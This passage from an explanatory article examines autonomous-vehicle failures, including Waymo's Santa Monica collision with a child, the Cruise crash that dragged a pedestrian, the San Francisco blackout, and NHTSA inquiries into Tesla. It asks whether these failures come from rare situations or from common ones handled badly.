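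The same reasoning applies to Waymo's human driver. If he takes a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², he travels about 8.8 metres while slowing from 17 mph to the 14 mph at which he hits the girl, so she must have been that far away when she appeared. Had he been driving at 14 mph, he would have stopped in 8.7 metres. Under these assumptions, a person with ordinary reflexes who had already slowed by 3 mph would have just avoided the girl, whereas the computer, which had faster reflexes but had not slowed beforehand, hit her.

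Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, raised this objection without doing the calculation. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) argues that Waymo's human model covers how a driver reacts once a danger is visible, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down. He describes a child appearing in front of a parked car at drop-off time as an ordinary event, "a Friday at school dropoff". He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

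FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* notes that the city's speed limit in school zones is 15 mph when children are present. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph one. The car was therefore within the posted limit at the point of impact, but the risk from hidden children hardly changes over 12 metres. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA lists a crossing guard and other children nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

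The car would probably have been at fault under Mobileye's rule for hidden pedestrians, which requires the car's average speed between the child becoming visible and the impact to be lower than the child's. If the girl was running at 10 km/h, a car slowing steadily from 27 km/h could not have met that condition. A written rule for this case already existed, but following it outside every school would mean driving well below the speed limit.

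In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a human benchmark called Reference Driver (ReD). It said ReD can represent a driver who anticipates risks and avoids the conflict altogether, which is what Koopman had found missing. The published tests don't show this. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with people in three scenarios: a car in front that brakes suddenly, an oncoming car that crosses the line, and a car that turns out of a side road without giving way. None involves a pedestrian or anyone hidden from view.

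The model also assumes that other people will follow the rules of the road, and drops that assumption when somebody breaks them. Schumann and colleagues included this because a model that allowed for every possible movement would take needless evasive action. This is a reasonable account of how people drive on ordinary streets, but outside a school, a careful driver expects children to break the rules before any of them has.

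### Cruise and the pedestrian thrown into its path

The clearest case of a rare situation involving several road users was a Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

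The first impact depended almost entirely on what two other people had done in the preceding seconds, but the dragging did not. In a recall report covering 950 vehicles, Cruise told NHTSA that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible when another car has scraped a door.

The case counts against both hand-written rules and learned driving. A hand-written procedure for the period after a collision caused harm in circumstances it didn't allow for. A network trained on recordings would have had almost no examples of a person under the car. Most people would stay put, even if they had never seen such a crash, because they know someone might be underneath. Cruise updated its software, but the update was never tested in driverless service, because California had already suspended the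 company's driverless permits and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars have a rule to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they had detected, and the outage produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly.

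Suppose, for illustration, that ten people answer requests from the cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 5 a minute and hardly wait. If an outage raises that to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front of the queue. The stopped cars block the junctions for everyone else while they wait.

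A dead traffic light is fairly common, but it was rare for so many to fail at once and for hundreds of cars with the same software to respond in the same way. Human drivers make many mistakes at dark junctions, though they don't all wait for a reply from the same office. Testing one simulated car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, however accurately the test reproduced the junction.

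### Federal inquiries into Tesla

NHTSA's investigations of Tesla's supervised software mostly concern familiar situations. The agency opened one in October 2025 after 58 incident reports, according to BGR, including reports of cars driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Drivers meet red lights all the time, the rule is as clear as any in traffic law, and Tesla's fleet must have recorded an enormous number of people obeying it.

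That makes a shortage of examples an unlikely explanation, but the cause isn't clear from the reports. The network may have matched the wrong light to its lane, or learned a shortcut such as following the car in front. Several reports came from one junction in Maryland, where NHTSA noted that Tesla had since acted to correct the problem. This clustering suggests that something about the junction's layout contributed to the failures. If the correction applied only to that junction, it would be a patch for a known case, much like one of Waymo's map changes.

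NHTSA opened the other inquiry, into poor visibility, in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency is examining whether the software can detect when its cameras' view is too poor, and whether it responds properly. A defensive driver responds to common glare and rare dense dust in the same way, by slowing down enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see. Kendall says Wayve's cars slow down in fog after training, so this habit can apparently be learned.

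Both inquiries involved crashes in which a human was supposed to be supervising the car, so the person failed as well as the software. That does not apply to the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, which NHTSA began investigating a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Rare events and common ones handled badly

| Case | How common was the situation? | Was there already a written rule? | Did other people's behaviour decide the outcome? | Did the fix hold? |
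|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | Every school day | Yes, state law | Little, apart from the remote agent's wrong answer | No at first; no citations since March 2026, by Waymo's account |
| Waymo, freeway work zones | Common | Yes, signs and cones | Little | No, cars entered another closure after four months |
| Waymo, traffic break | Uncommon | Yes, drivers must obey police | Yes | Not yet known |
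| Waymo, flooded roads | Uncommon, but expected in heavy rain | Weather limits, tightened in April 2026 | No | The stopgap apparently didn't |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | Common setting, rare collision | Speed limits | Yes, a child ran out | Not yet known |
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | Extremely rare | Yes, and following it caused harm | Yes, in the first impact | Never tested in driverless service |
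| Waymo, blackout | Common at one junction, rare across a city | Yes, treat as a four-way stop | Partly | Not yet known |
| Tesla, red lights | Constant | Yes | Little | Not yet known |
| Tesla, poor visibility | From common glare to rare dust | Yes, drive to suit conditions | Little | Not yet known |

Only the Cruise crash and the traffic break were clearly rare multi-agent situations, and Santa Monica partly was. In most of the other cases, the situation was familiar and the rule was already in the law or the software. The failures came from conflicting priorities, missed detections or the people and procedures around the car, and Mobileye's argument about scarce data explains little of that. The cases also don't suggest that written rules are enough, since several of these cars had the rule and broke it.

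The way these cases are selected limits what can be concluded from them. A fault in a common situation recurs until somebody notices a pattern, but a fault in an interaction that occurs once in 200 million miles may cause a single crash that looks like bad luck. Investigators will therefore find more faults in common situations than in rare ones, even if both kinds are equally numerous.

### What case reports leave out

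Case reports rarely record how often a car handled the same situation correctly. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. That number mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet, because it isn't adjusted for the miles each company drove. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

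Waymo has said it is confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do, while Koopman thinks the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse. Settling the question would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed.

Reporting is also uneven. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and the traffic break drew wide attention because somebody filmed it. According to NPR, when NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, it inferred from Waymo's two million miles a week that other incidents had probably gone unreported. A company that reports its own faults promptly can look worse than one that doesn't. Nobody files a report when a car slows down outside a school and is therefore still well back when a child runs out.

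Recall reports are often weakest on causes. Companies write the reports themselves and can ask regulators to withhold details as confidential. In its reports on school buses and work zones, Waymo left blank the space on NHTSA's form for the cause of the defect, though it explained part of the cause elsewhere in each report. It did not say whether its onboard check had examined and approved the faulty plans or had lacked a rule that covered them.
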